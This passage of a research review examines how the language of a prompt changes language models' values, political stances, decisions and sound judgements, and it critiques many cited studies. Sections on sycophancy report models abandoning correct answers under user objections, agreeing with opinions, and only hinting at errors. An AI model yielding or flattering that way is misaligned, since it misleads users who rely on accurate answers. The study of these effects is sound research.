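Recent models are much better at representing a named country. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries, placing their answers on a two-dimensional map of values. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey position. Naming the country cut this to between 0.15 and 0.24, clearly better than guessing the centre of the map, which is 0.40 units from the average country. The older models tested by Sukiennik and colleagues failed a similar test for most countries, though on a different questionnaire.

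The remaining errors don't correspond to the amount of text in a language. Four of the five worst-placed countries were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and most of their languages have plenty of text online. The models' answers about a country were also out of date. Gemini's resembled a survey from 4.5 years before the latest one, and Claude's resembled one from 7 years before. Naming the year of the latest survey didn't help. Since the surveys are several years old, a model may be further from people's present values than the distances suggest.

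Daryani and colleagues didn't vary the prompt language, but *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* used local languages for 101 survey questions across 13 language-country pairs. It compares prompts that rely on language alone with three that name the country. One names it as the user's home, one as the home of the model's persona, and one as the population whose answers the model should predict. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Naming the country often changed the answers considerably, but didn't always bring them closer to those of the people who live there.

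## Case reports and tests of political stance, agreement and choice

Few people ask a chat assistant to fill in a values questionnaire. They are more likely to ask it to explain a political text, react to an opinion or decide whether to accept an offer, and the answer may change what they believe or do.

### One document in Russian and Ukrainian

In May 2019, just after Volodymyr Zelensky became president of Ukraine, a group of civil society organisations published a statement listing "red lines" for him, such as holding a referendum on the terms of talks with Russia or delaying the country's move towards the EU and NATO. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 analyse the statement in two conversations, one in Russian and one in Ukrainian. Smirnov made the same three requests in both, first giving a link to the English text and asking for a translation, then asking what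 the statement meant politically, and finally asking who the signatories were, whose interests they represented, and how the statement differed from a classic civil society appeal.

Both conversations gave the same basic facts, including that Zelensky had won 73% of the vote. They described those facts very differently:

| | Russian conversation | Ukrainian conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | "manifesto of limited sovereignty" | "political declaration of conditions of loyalty" |
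| The signatories | "quasi-elite" | "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" |
| Their role | "ideological supervision" | "normative restraint" from below |

Smirnov finds that the Russian answers resemble Russian state media's account of Ukrainian activists, while the Ukrainian answers use the vocabulary of Western political science. The contrast is smaller in the full transcripts, where the Ukrainian answers also describe the statement as an ultimatum with veiled threats of instability and point out that the signatories do not represent the whole people.

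Some of the difference came from ChatGPT's own translations, which it produced before each analysis. In the Russian translation, the signatories "categorically" disagree with the president, accuse him of a "complete" lack of understanding and warn of "devastating" consequences. In the Ukrainian translation, they disagree "firmly", accuse him of a lack of understanding without calling it complete, and warn of "negative" consequences. In its Russian analysis, ChatGPT then quoted the three stronger phrases as proof that the statement was meant to mobilise people. The two analyses might have differed less if they had used one fixed translation per language, checked by a bilingual reader.

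The third request was not neutral either. Smirnov copied it from follow-up questions that ChatGPT had suggested in the Russian conversation, but ChatGPT had suggested different questions in the Ukrainian one. All three Russian phrases in the table come from the answer to that request.

The case shows that two people can get conflicting assessments of the same document in ordinary use. It doesn't show how often this happens, or even that language was the cause, because Smirnov ran each conversation only once and two conversations in Russian might also have differed. A better test would repeat each conversation twenty times and have the answers rated in English by people who don't know the original language of each answer. It would also need documents on other subjects.

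### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked each question many times and in far more languages. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with twenty statements about the war, ten that favoured Russia's position and ten that favoured Ukraine's. In one pair, one statement blamed the war on NATO's expansion and the other on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model rated each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 ratings. The models received no system prompt.

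The balance is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. If a model's averages were 10 and 80 out of 100, its balance would be −70.

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

The models favoured Ukraine's position in every language, including Russian. The gap of 25.5 points between Russian and Ukrainian supports Smirnov's general finding. Chupilkin also calculated a balance for each country from its official languages, and these averaged −47.92. Russian is only 3 points from that average and Ukrainian is almost 23, so most of the gap comes from the answers in Ukrainian.

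Chupilkin found that the balances were closer to Russia's position in countries where more people view Russia favourably (r = 0.57 across 35 countries), and closer to Ukraine's in countries that give Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (r = −0.71 across 41 donors). The pattern appeared in all three models and held when any one pair of statements was removed.

The models' weak grasp of some languages could produce part of this pattern. The Central African Republic has the most Russia-leaning balance of any country, −38.25. If that figure averages its two official languages, French and Sango, French must be at about −49, close to the world average, and the country's position comes entirely from Sango. Chupilkin points to Russian military support for the country, but a simpler explanation is that the models understand Sango poorly and default to the middle of the scale,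 which would bring the balance closer to zero. Poor comprehension may also strengthen the correlation with aid, because many of the most generous donors are European countries whose languages the models know well. Translation errors could have the same effects, since the translations were checked only automatically. Adding statements with known answers, such as simple facts about geography, would show how well the models understand each language.

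Comprehension can't easily explain the gap between Russian and Ukrainian, since models have far more Russian text to learn from. The content of the training text is a more likely cause.

### State media in the training text

The best evidence that training text can have this effect comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, and found that 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was 3% to 24%.

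They then trained the open model Llama 2 13B on additional Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and general Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Because the researchers changed the training text themselves, this experiment gives stronger evidence about causes than comparisons of finished models.

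The same team also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. According to their project page, *Cross-National Audit*, they asked each model about 135 politically sensitive questions per country, in English and in the local language. They translated the answers, and a model then judged which was more favourable. The less press freedom a country had, the more the local language tended to produce the favourable answer. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the Chinese findings apply elsewhere.

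Language seems to matter most on questions where a government has a strong position. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, had American and Chinese models write about 60 political issues. On issues concerning China, especially sovereignty and human rights, the prompt's language affected the slant more than the model's country of origin did. On American issues, the country of origin predicted the slant better. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found no general difference in left-right stance between English and four other Western languages, but many differences between models.

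Models do not always favour a country's position more when asked in its language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model was 40 percentage points more biased towards Beijing's position on Taiwan in English than in Chinese. The paper suggests that the model may have been deliberately trained on propaganda for foreigners, but calls this speculative. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal changes when it translated questions about rival countries into Russian, French and Chinese.

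General political tests are also less stable than the study of Western languages suggests. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a popular online test, in English, Spanish and French. In four or five of the ten pairs of models, the order reversed when the language changed. About five would reverse if the rankings in two languages were unrelated. Knowing that one model is to the left of another in English therefore barely helps predict their order in Spanish, perhaps because the models are so close together that small changes reverse them.

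### Agreeing with a friend's opinion

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) tested it in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, using 353 opinions from tweets about abortion, feminism, atheism and climate change. Each prompt began "One of my friends thinks that", gave the opinion and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. GPT-4o translated the prompts into five languages and sorted the replies. The table gives the number of replies that agreed, disagreed and were neutral, in that order.

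| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11 / 14 / 328 | 63 / 39 / 251 | 39 / 219 / 95 |
| Arabic | 73 / 96 / 184 | 160 / 0 / 193 | 126 / 195 / 32 |
| Chinese | 29 / 23 / 301 | 63 / 15 / 275 | 151 / 46 / 156 |
| French | 42 / 33 / 278 | 62 / 66 / 225 | 153 / 33 / 167 |
| Spanish | 14 / 118 / 221 | 87 / 0 / 266 | 123 / 140 / 90 |
| Portuguese | 20 / 49 / 284 | 37 / 1 / 315 | 7 / 159 / 187 |

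GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of the opinions in Arabic and 18% in English. Gemini agreed with 43% in French and 2% in Portuguese. Aldahlawi and colleagues measured the overall effect of language with Cramér's V, which is 0 when language makes no difference and 1 when it fully determines the answer. When they counted the two answers other than agreement as one, V was 0.35 for Gemini, 0.27 for GPT-4o mini and 0.21 for Claude.

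They also report V for all three answers and conclude that Claude, at 0.35, depends most on language. That figure doesn't match their counts, which give about 0.27 for Claude, 0.28 for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for Gemini. Gemini therefore depends most on language by either measure.

It is doubtful that these differences are sycophancy. The opinion belongs to a friend, so a user who dislikes it might be pleased if the model disagreed. The model may instead take a different position in Arabic. Aldahlawi and colleagues found that Claude accepted 10% of the opinions in only one of the six languages, Gemini 31% and GPT-4o mini 33%. The opinions accepted only in Arabic were mainly against feminism and abortion. A sycophantic model would agree equally with opinions on the other side, so testing each opinion together with its opposite would separate the two explanations.

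The Spanish example printed in the paper lacks the question about the model's stance. If other Spanish prompts lacked it too, the Spanish results aren't comparable with the rest.

### Yielding or not knowing

Questions with a right answer allow a cleaner test. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) recorded a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then objected to it, using two sets of 100 questions in six languages. They used four forms of objection, such as "That is incorrect" or a claim that most people disagree, and never suggested another answer. The table shows the outcomes, in percent, for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

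| Model | Right, kept | Right, changed | Wrong, kept | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 23.4 | 11.0 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.8 | 22.9 | 9.5 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.5 | 16.5 | 8.3 | 14.7 |

Pokharel and Agrawal use the term "true sycophancy" only when the model abandons a right answer. Counting every changed answer would give Llama a rate of 65%, although in most of those cases its first answer was wrong.

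Weaker knowledge can look like greater eagerness to please, because all three models changed wrong answers much more readily than right ones. GPT-5.4 mini was right at first 77% of the time. It gave up 21% of its right answers and 64% of its wrong ones, so it changed 0.77 × 21% + 0.23 × 64% = 31% of its answers. If it were right only 40% of the time in another language and reacted to objections the same way, it would change 0.40 × 21% + 0.60 × 64% = 47% of its answers. The total would rise by half even though the model was no more willing to abandon a right answer. Changing a wrong answer can even be useful, since 40% to 45% of these changes led to the right one.

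Knowledge doesn't fully explain how often a model gives up right answers under pressure. Qwen did best in English, answering 70% of questions correctly, but it gave up 64% of those answers under pressure. In Japanese it answered 60% correctly and gave up only 10% of those. One possible reason is that developers train models to be agreeable mostly with English examples, so the habit is weaker in Japanese. Another is that Qwen reacts less to objections in a language it understands less well.

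A single right answer is also poor evidence of knowledge. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) tested seven open models in six African languages. The models answered about 35% of the four-option questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Of 1,415 right answers, only 611 were still right after the researchers changed the order of the options. Many of the others were probably lucky guesses, and changing a lucky guess doesn't show that a model abandoned something it knew. Rephrasing one follow-up message in Twi, a language of Ghana, also cut the share of cases in which Qwen3 switched to a suggested wrong answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. A difference between two languages could easily come from how a message happened to be phrased in each.

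*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) also distinguishes between failing to recognize an error and going along with it. It compares asking a model directly whether a false statement is true with mentioning it in a request for study materials or academic papers. Models objected less in the second case, even to errors they could identify when asked. Their objections were also less direct in some languages. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most replies that objected only hinted at the error, for instance by calling the statement controversial. An experiment with 300 people suggests that such replies may leave readers believing the error. The paper notes that earlier studies disagree about whether models are more sycophantic in languages other than English. This disagreement could arise if some studies count a hint as a correction and others count it as a failure.

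### The price of an hour's wait

Language can also change decisions that a model makes for someone. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, told six models to act as a user's assistant. The user has arrived at an appointment and can get a partial refund for waiting another 60 minutes, and the model must accept or decline with a single word. The researchers tried 100 amounts from €0.10 to €1,000, five times each, and estimated the amount that each model would accept half of the time. These are the results in euros:

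| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

Switching from English to another language raised the price in 16 of 18 comparisons. For Mixtral it rose more than a hundredfold in Dutch and Chinese, and for Llama more than a thousandfold in Chinese. Cedro and colleagues report an average Chinese price of €336, but this comes almost entirely from the two models that refused every offer, which they count as €1,000 each. The median, which better represents a typical model, was €3.57 in English, €6.77 in French, €6.74 in Dutch and €5.35 in Chinese.

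A model might infer where the user lives from the language and set higher asking prices where living costs are higher. Claude and GPT-4o partly fit this idea, with the highest prices in Dutch and the lowest in Chinese. But DeepSeek and Gemini set their highest prices in Chinese, and living costs in Britain, France and the Netherlands differ far too little to explain Mixtral's elevenfold rise from English to French. Cedro and colleagues also doubt this explanation.

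Currency confusion is no more convincing as an explanation. The offers were in euros, which French and Dutch speakers use every day, so those languages should cause no confusion. In Chinese, a model might treat the number as an amount in yuan. One euro is worth roughly eight yuan, so this mistake should multiply the price by about eight. Instead, the price rose by a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek and 3.5 for Gemini, fell for GPT-4o and Claude, and exceeded the measured range for the other two. Cedro and colleagues didn't test other currencies. Offering the same sum in pounds, euros and yuan, with the user's city stated each time, would test both explanations directly.

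The refusals of offers up to €1,000 look more like a general tendency to answer "no" than a high value placed on the user's time. Even in English, some models declined €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. Chinese also has no single word for "yes", so a scoring program that missed some ways of accepting would count some acceptances as refusals. Replacing "yes" and "no" with two numbered options, and swapping their order, would help rule out both problems.

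Mixtral's price was unstable in English too. It rose from €7.95 to €31.98 when the appointment was with a doctor, and fell to €0.55 when the model reasoned before answering. Llama's result is harder to explain, because its price stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 through every change to the English prompt but rose sixfold in French. The researchers translated the whole prompt, so the increase could come from the instructions, the description of the offer or the required one-word answer.

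## Tests of sound and word feeling with bilingual prompts

*From Monolingual to Bilingual* (Yuan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the language of the prompt also changes judgements such as whether an invented word sounds round. These seem closer to perception than a model's opinions and asking prices, which depend on information about the world in its training text. Some prompts were entirely in Dutch or Chinese, and others combined an English system prompt with a Dutch or Chinese user message. The paper concludes that models can simulate the perceptual habits of a language's speakers, which is a much stronger claim than that the output changes.

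### What people hear in unfamiliar words

Most people match the invented word "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a spiky one. For *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems*, Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues (2022) played recordings of the two words to 917 speakers of 25 languages. They estimate that 72% of people match both words in the expected way. All 21 Swedish speakers did so, but only 36% of the Romanian speakers and fewer than half of the Turkish and Mandarin speakers did.

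The second human finding concerns valence, or how positive or negative a word feels. Louwerse and Qu (2017), whose experiments inspired the tests on models, studied words that begin with a nasal, a consonant such as *m* or *n*. Such words have slightly more negative meanings than other words in English, Dutch and German, but slightly more positive meanings in Chinese. When 50 Dutch and 50 Chinese speakers judged words with neutral meanings in their own language, the Dutch speakers judged words beginning with a nasal more negatively than the others, and the Chinese speakers judged them more positively.

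In a second experiment, the same pattern appeared when new participants judged the other group's words, which they could not understand. Across the two experiments, speakers of both languages judged both lists, so the choice of words can't explain the contrast. A third experiment used spoken versions of the unfamiliar words. The pattern appeared again but was much weaker. It accounted for about 3% of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings, compared with 18% for the written words.

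Sound is generally a weak clue to meaning. Louwerse and Qu's classifier used 105 features of how words sound to tell positive words from negative ones, and was right 55% to 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Probing Cross-Family Sound Symbolism in 27 Languages*, trained a classifier to tell words for "large" from words for "small" by their sounds. It was right 54.4% of the time after they suppressed clues about which languages are related.

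### The tasks and the prompts

The sound task used 648 invented three-syllable words from *Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023). The third syllable repeats the first, as in *kitaki* and *bodubo*. The spiky words use the consonants *p, t, k, s, h* and *x* with the vowels *e, i* and *a*. The round words use *b, d, g, m, n* and *l* with *o, u* and *a*. Each set of letters makes 18 syllables, so choosing the first two syllables gives 18 × 18 = 324 words of each kind. The labels are based on spelling, and nobody asked people to rate these particular words.

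For the word-feeling task, Yuan and colleagues took English words that people had rated for valence, labelled each one positive or negative, and translated them into Dutch and Chinese with Google Translate. To imitate the experiment with unfamiliar words, they had the Dutch persona judge Chinese words in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and the Chinese persona judge Dutch words.

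They tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both now old, with random sampling turned off. Every system prompt began by calling the model a helpful assistant and then assigned a persona:

| Condition | Persona in the system prompt | Language of system prompt | Language of user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | "You are a native speaker of English and do not speak any other language." | English | English |
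| Dutch only | The same, but for Dutch | Dutch | Dutch |
| Chinese only | The same, but for Mandarin | Chinese | Chinese |
| Bilingual, Dutch | "You are a bilingual speaker of English and standard Dutch" | English | Dutch |
| Bilingual, Chinese | The same, but for English and Mandarin | English | Chinese |

Each of the two bilingual personas spoke only two languages. In the sound task, the English user message read "Imagine a shape that represents the following word. Is the shape round or spiky?", followed by the word and a request for a one-word answer. In the word-feeling task, the question was whether the word "has a positive or negative meaning".

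### The scores

The table shows how often each model's answers agreed with the labels, in percent. "Change" is the bilingual score minus the same-language score.

| Model and language | Sound, same-language | Sound, bilingual | Change | Feeling, same-language | Feeling, bilingual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 70.52 | | | 99.17 | | |
| Llama, Dutch | 64.81 | 51.08 | −13.73 | 56.17 | 49.67 | −6.50 |
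| Llama, Chinese | 60.65 | 50.31 | −10.34 | 86.67 | 82.83 | −3.84 |
| Qwen, English | 57.87 | | | 96.33 | | |
| Qwen, Dutch | 66.20 | 66.51 | +0.31 | 21.00 | 67.50 | +46.50 |
| Qwen, Chinese | 13.43 | 19.29 | +5.86 | 35.50 | 25.83 | −9.67 |

The changes are large, but they don't show that a model's answers moved closer to those of Dutch or Chinese speakers, because there are no answers from those speakers to compare with. The word-feeling labels come from English ratings, and the sound labels come from a spelling rule. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores outside English don't measure true accuracy and treat them as a sign of how far language shifts the answers.

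With the bilingual prompt, Llama's score on Dutch sounds fell 13.73 points, from 64.81% to 51.08%. A model that answered "round" to every word would score 50%, so Llama shows hardly any sign of the bouba-kiki effect under this prompt, which is different from showing a Dutch version of it.

Qwen's gain of 46.50 points on Dutch word feeling is just as hard to interpret, because Qwen scored only 21% with the all-Dutch prompt. If half of the words were positive, guessing would give 50%, so 29 points of the gain would only bring Qwen up to chance. Something must have gone wrong with that prompt, and adding English mostly fixed it. The change of 0.31 points on Dutch sounds amounts to two words out of 648.

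### What 13% on a two-way choice could mean

Under the all-Chinese prompt, Qwen agreed with the labels on 87 of the 648 invented words (13.43%). Random guessing would almost always give between 46% and 54%, so the low score must have a systematic cause, and there are at least three possible causes.

Qwen may really have matched the sounds the other way round, calling words like *kitaki* round and words like *bodubo* spiky, but Mandarin speakers don't do this. *Hearing Like Humans?* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of the earlier human experiment word by word. Mandarin speakers matched "bouba" to the rounded shape 52% of the time and "kiki" to the spiky one 54% of the time. A model that imitated them would score near 50%.

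Many of Qwen's answers may instead have been in the wrong form. The scoring accepted only exact words, and Yuan and colleagues report that it rejected synonyms such as "joyful" for "positive". In the sound task, Qwen might have answered 圆 (round) when the scorer expected 圆形 (round shape). If only 27% of its answers had the right form and those were guesses, it would score about 13%. The "joyful" example may also mean that Qwen sometimes answered Chinese questions in English, which an English system prompt would make more likely. If so, the reply language would account for part of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

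The third possibility is a mistake in the analysis, such as swapped labels for the two Chinese answers. If the labels were swapped, the correct score would be 86.57%, the highest in the sound task, and Qwen would show its strongest bouba-kiki effect in Chinese. Counting the "round", "spiky" and unusable answers for each kind of word would show which explanation is right.

The ten example words that Yuan and colleagues print apparently come from a different list than the 648 words, so they don't help explain Qwen's overall scores. Qwen judges all ten correctly under the all-Chinese prompt, which would be very unlikely for a random sample if its overall score is 13.43%. It judges all ten wrongly under the bilingual prompt, although its overall score there is higher. The examples include *bowa* and *zaza*, which have two syllables and contain letters that the 648 words never use. *Gobo* is labelled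 "spiky", although *g*, *b* and *o* all belong to the round group.

### Word feeling or word meaning

The size of the word-feeling test is also uncertain. Yuan and colleagues report 1,034 words, but their scores don't fit that total. Llama scored 99.17% in English, while 1,025 correct answers out of 1,034 would give 99.13% and 1,026 would give 99.23%. All ten scores match multiples of 1/600 (99.17% is 595 out of 600), so the models probably judged 600 words.

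It isn't clear which 600 words these were or how many of them were negative. A model that always answers "negative" gets a score equal to the share of negative words. In another set of ten examples, Qwen called nine words negative under the all-Dutch prompt. If it did the same throughout the test and only about a fifth of the words were negative, that would explain its 21% score. Such an uneven selection would be odd, though, and unusable answers could also have produced the low score.

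A simpler explanation for Llama's high scores is that it recognised Dutch words such as *gezondheid* (health). In the role of someone who speaks only Mandarin, it judged 86.67% of the Dutch words correctly. A person who knew no Dutch could not do this, since the sound of a word gives only about 55% accuracy. Llama must have used its knowledge of Dutch despite the persona, and the question made this more likely by asking about the word's meaning. Louwerse and Qu used neutral words that their participants couldn't read, so meaning couldn't guide the answers.

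The comparison between Dutch and Chinese has the same problem. Llama scored 30.50 points higher with the all-Chinese prompt than with the all-Dutch one, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that its sense of valence responds more to a Chinese context. But the Chinese prompt contained Dutch words, while the Dutch prompt contained pinyin. The printed examples of pinyin have no tone marks, which makes many of them ambiguous. In the test, *qu* stands for a word meaning "maggot", but it can also mean "go" or "song". Llama may therefore have scored higher with the Chinese prompt because it reads Dutch better than pinyin without tone marks.

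The wording of the question also differed. Both messages first asked about the word's meaning, but the Chinese one then asked about the feeling the word gives, while the Dutch one asked whether the model finds it positive or negative.

### The nasal-initial examples

Yuan and colleagues see the human pattern in some of Qwen's answers. Qwen judged the word for "problem" positive under the Dutch prompts and negative under the all-Chinese one, which they say matches each group's intuitions. But the positive judgement contradicts the pattern, because the Dutch persona saw the Chinese word *ma fan*, which begins with a nasal, and a Dutch speaker should have leaned towards a negative judgement. The negative judgement can't test the pattern, because the Chinese persona saw *probleem*, which doesn't begin with a nasal.

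The ten examples each have a Dutch and a Chinese form, and only two of these 20 words begin with a nasal, *ma fan* and *made* (Dutch for "maggot"). Under the all-Dutch prompt, Qwen called *ma fan* positive, against the human pattern, and called none of the other nine words positive. Under the all-Chinese prompt, it called *made* positive, as the human pattern predicts, but it also called *dood* (death) and *rover* (robber) positive. Since only one of the two nasal words fits the human pattern, they are no evidence that Qwen follows it.

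Yuan and colleagues could check this properly without new runs by sorting their existing answers by whether the word starts with a nasal consonant, then comparing how often each model called the words in each group positive. Words with clearly positive or negative meanings are poorly suited to this test, but a strong effect of the first consonant should still be visible.

### Reading the layers with probes

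Yuan and colleagues also looked for the two kinds of judgement inside the models. Both models process text in 80 successive layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something about the input from these numbers.

The researchers run the model on each prompt and save its hidden states at about every tenth layer. They then train a separate probe for each of those layers on 80% of the words and their labels, without changing the language model itself, and test whether the probe can predict the labels of the remaining 20%.

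In the sound task, the probes reached almost 100% in the last layers of both models, whatever the language of the prompt. With Llama, they improved fastest with the English prompt, from 59% at the first layer to 99% at the tenth. They improved more slowly with the bilingual Chinese prompt, reaching 84% at layer 20, compared with 97% for the all-Chinese prompt. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that a bilingual prompt delays or disturbs the model's processing of sound.

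A probe can get a perfect score without any sense of sound, however. The spiky words use only the consonants *p, t, k, s, h* and *x*, and the round words use none of them, so a probe can predict the label from the first letter. Every syllable also appears many times in the probe's training data, because each kind of word uses only 18 syllables.

Two checks would make the result more informative. The researchers could divide the consonants into two arbitrary groups, such as *p, s, x, b, m, l* and the rest, relabel the words by their first letter, and train new probes. If those did equally well, the original probes would show only that the model encodes spelling. The researchers could also train a probe without any words containing *k* or *m*, then test it only on those words. A probe that had found a general direction for "round" should still classify them well.

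The probes did better on word feeling with Chinese prompts than with Dutch ones. Llama's probes reached about 90% with the all-Chinese prompt. With the all-Dutch prompt, they levelled off at 74% and fell to 59% at the last layer. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model encodes valence more robustly under a Chinese identity. But the word lists differ in this test too, and a probe is unlikely to find the valence of a pinyin word that Llama hadn't understood. If the probes used the same 600 words, each test set had only 120, so a score of 74% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

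Even when a probe works well, the model may not use the information that the probe finds, because a hidden state includes details of the prompt that have no influence on the answer. Llama's answers to the bilingual Dutch sound prompt were no better than chance, although a probe could recover the right label almost every time. On Dutch word feeling, the bilingual prompt raised Qwen's score from 21% to 67.5%, while the accuracy of its probe fell to about 54% in the deepest layer. To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information in the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

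### A design that separates the causes

The comparison between same-language and bilingual prompts changes two things at once. Yuan and colleagues switched the system prompt from Dutch to English and also turned a speaker of Dutch alone into a bilingual. With the user message always in Dutch, they tested two of the four possible combinations:

| | System prompt in Dutch | System prompt in English |
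|---|---|---|
| **Speaks only Dutch** | Tested | Not tested |
| **Speaks English and Dutch** | Not tested | Tested |

Testing the two missing combinations would show whether the persona or the language of the system prompt caused the changes. Persona and language probably have different effects, since Won and Hu found that a native-speaker persona doesn't reproduce the advice models give in the persona's native language.

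A fuller design would add a system prompt without a persona and test every system prompt with an English user message as well. That makes 2 system-prompt languages × 3 persona options × 2 message languages = 12 conditions for Dutch and 12 for Chinese. The two sets share the all-English condition without a persona, so there are 23 conditions in total.

Every condition should use the same words, ideally invented ones, because a model can't know their meaning. Half would begin with a nasal. The result for each condition would be the share of nasal-initial words the model calls positive minus the share for the other words. If models follow the human pattern, this difference should be below zero for Dutch and above zero for Chinese. With 50 words of each kind, as in the human experiments, the difference would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Using 500 of each would reduce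 the margin to about 6 points, and the whole experiment would then take 23,000 answers per model.

Numbered options would avoid the trouble with synonyms, as long as the researchers swapped the order of the options and reported unusable answers separately. Dutch and Mandarin speakers would also have to judge the same invented words. Without their judgments, the experiment could show only that the answers change with the prompt.

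### Later tests in several languages

Nobody appears to have run that experiment, but Tsai and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the prompt's language. They played the original recordings of "bouba" and "kiki" to eight models that accept speech and asked whether each word sounded rounded or pointed. The question was translated into 25 languages, and the models were given no persona. Tsai and colleagues analysed the ten languages with the fewest unusable answers, using 30 answers per word in each language. The table shows five of these languages, with the percentage of rounded answers for "bouba" first in each pair and the percentage of pointed answers for "kiki" second.

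| Language | People | GPT-Audio-1.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88 / 88 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 33 / 37 |
| Japanese | 89 / 95 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 77 / 17 |
| Mandarin | 52 / 54 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 63 | 70 / 53 |
| French | 92 / 78 | 97 / 79 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 20 |
| German | 91 / 79 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 50 | 80 / 73 |

The language of the question clearly changed some models' answers, since the recordings stayed the same. Gemini called both words rounded every time when asked in English, but told them apart perfectly when asked in Japanese. These changes don't match the differences between speakers of each language. English speakers show a strong effect, but Gemini showed none in English. GPT-Audio gave the expected answer every time in Mandarin, although Mandarin speakers are close to chance. The comparison isn't exact, because people matched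 the words to shapes and the models chose between two adjectives.

Some of the differences come from response biases, such as a preference for the option listed first. Qwen3-Omni chose "rounded" 89% of the time when that option came first and 45% when it came second. Gemini made no mistakes when matching the two famous words to pictures, but it may know them from its training text. On 536 less familiar invented words, its roundness ratings correlated only weakly with people's (r = 0.39). The best model reached 0.47, while the reliability of the ratings would have allowed a correlation of about 0.84.

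*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) kept its prompts entirely in Italian and either included or omitted a persona, a statement that the model was a young native speaker who should rely on its intuition. In one task, five models chose which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real word, for example whether *enfi* or *mavinchi* was closer to *alcolismo* (alcoholism). In the other, they matched an invented word to one of two real ones. Averaged over the models, the persona had no detectable effect on agreement with 60 Italian speakers in either task. Small effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average. With the persona, agreement in the second task rose from 56.4% to 59.7% for GPT-4o and fell from 50.7% to 44.3% for Minerva, a model trained largely on Italian.

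In the first task, the models' agreement with people ranged from 48.5% to 58.8%, below the 66.3% for fastText, an older program that represents a word by its overlapping letter sequences. The researchers had used fastText to choose the words, which probably raised its score. But Chen and colleagues suggest that tokenizers also lowered the models' agreement. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the invented word *silargloipe* into *sil*, *arg*, *lo* and *ipe*, and none of these pieces resembles a meaningful part of an Italian word. If they are right, a model's response to an invented word depends partly on where the tokenizer splits it.

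Models do better when the words differ by a single letter and the question concerns a simple quality such as size. Zhao (2026), in *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rate thousands of invented words such as *brev* and *brov*. Speakers of five languages then heard pairs of such words and chose, for example, the one that sounded bigger. On 40 randomly drawn letter contrasts, their choices matched the predictions from the models' ratings 68.4% of the time overall, 69.1% for Mandarin speakers and 70.3% for English speakers.

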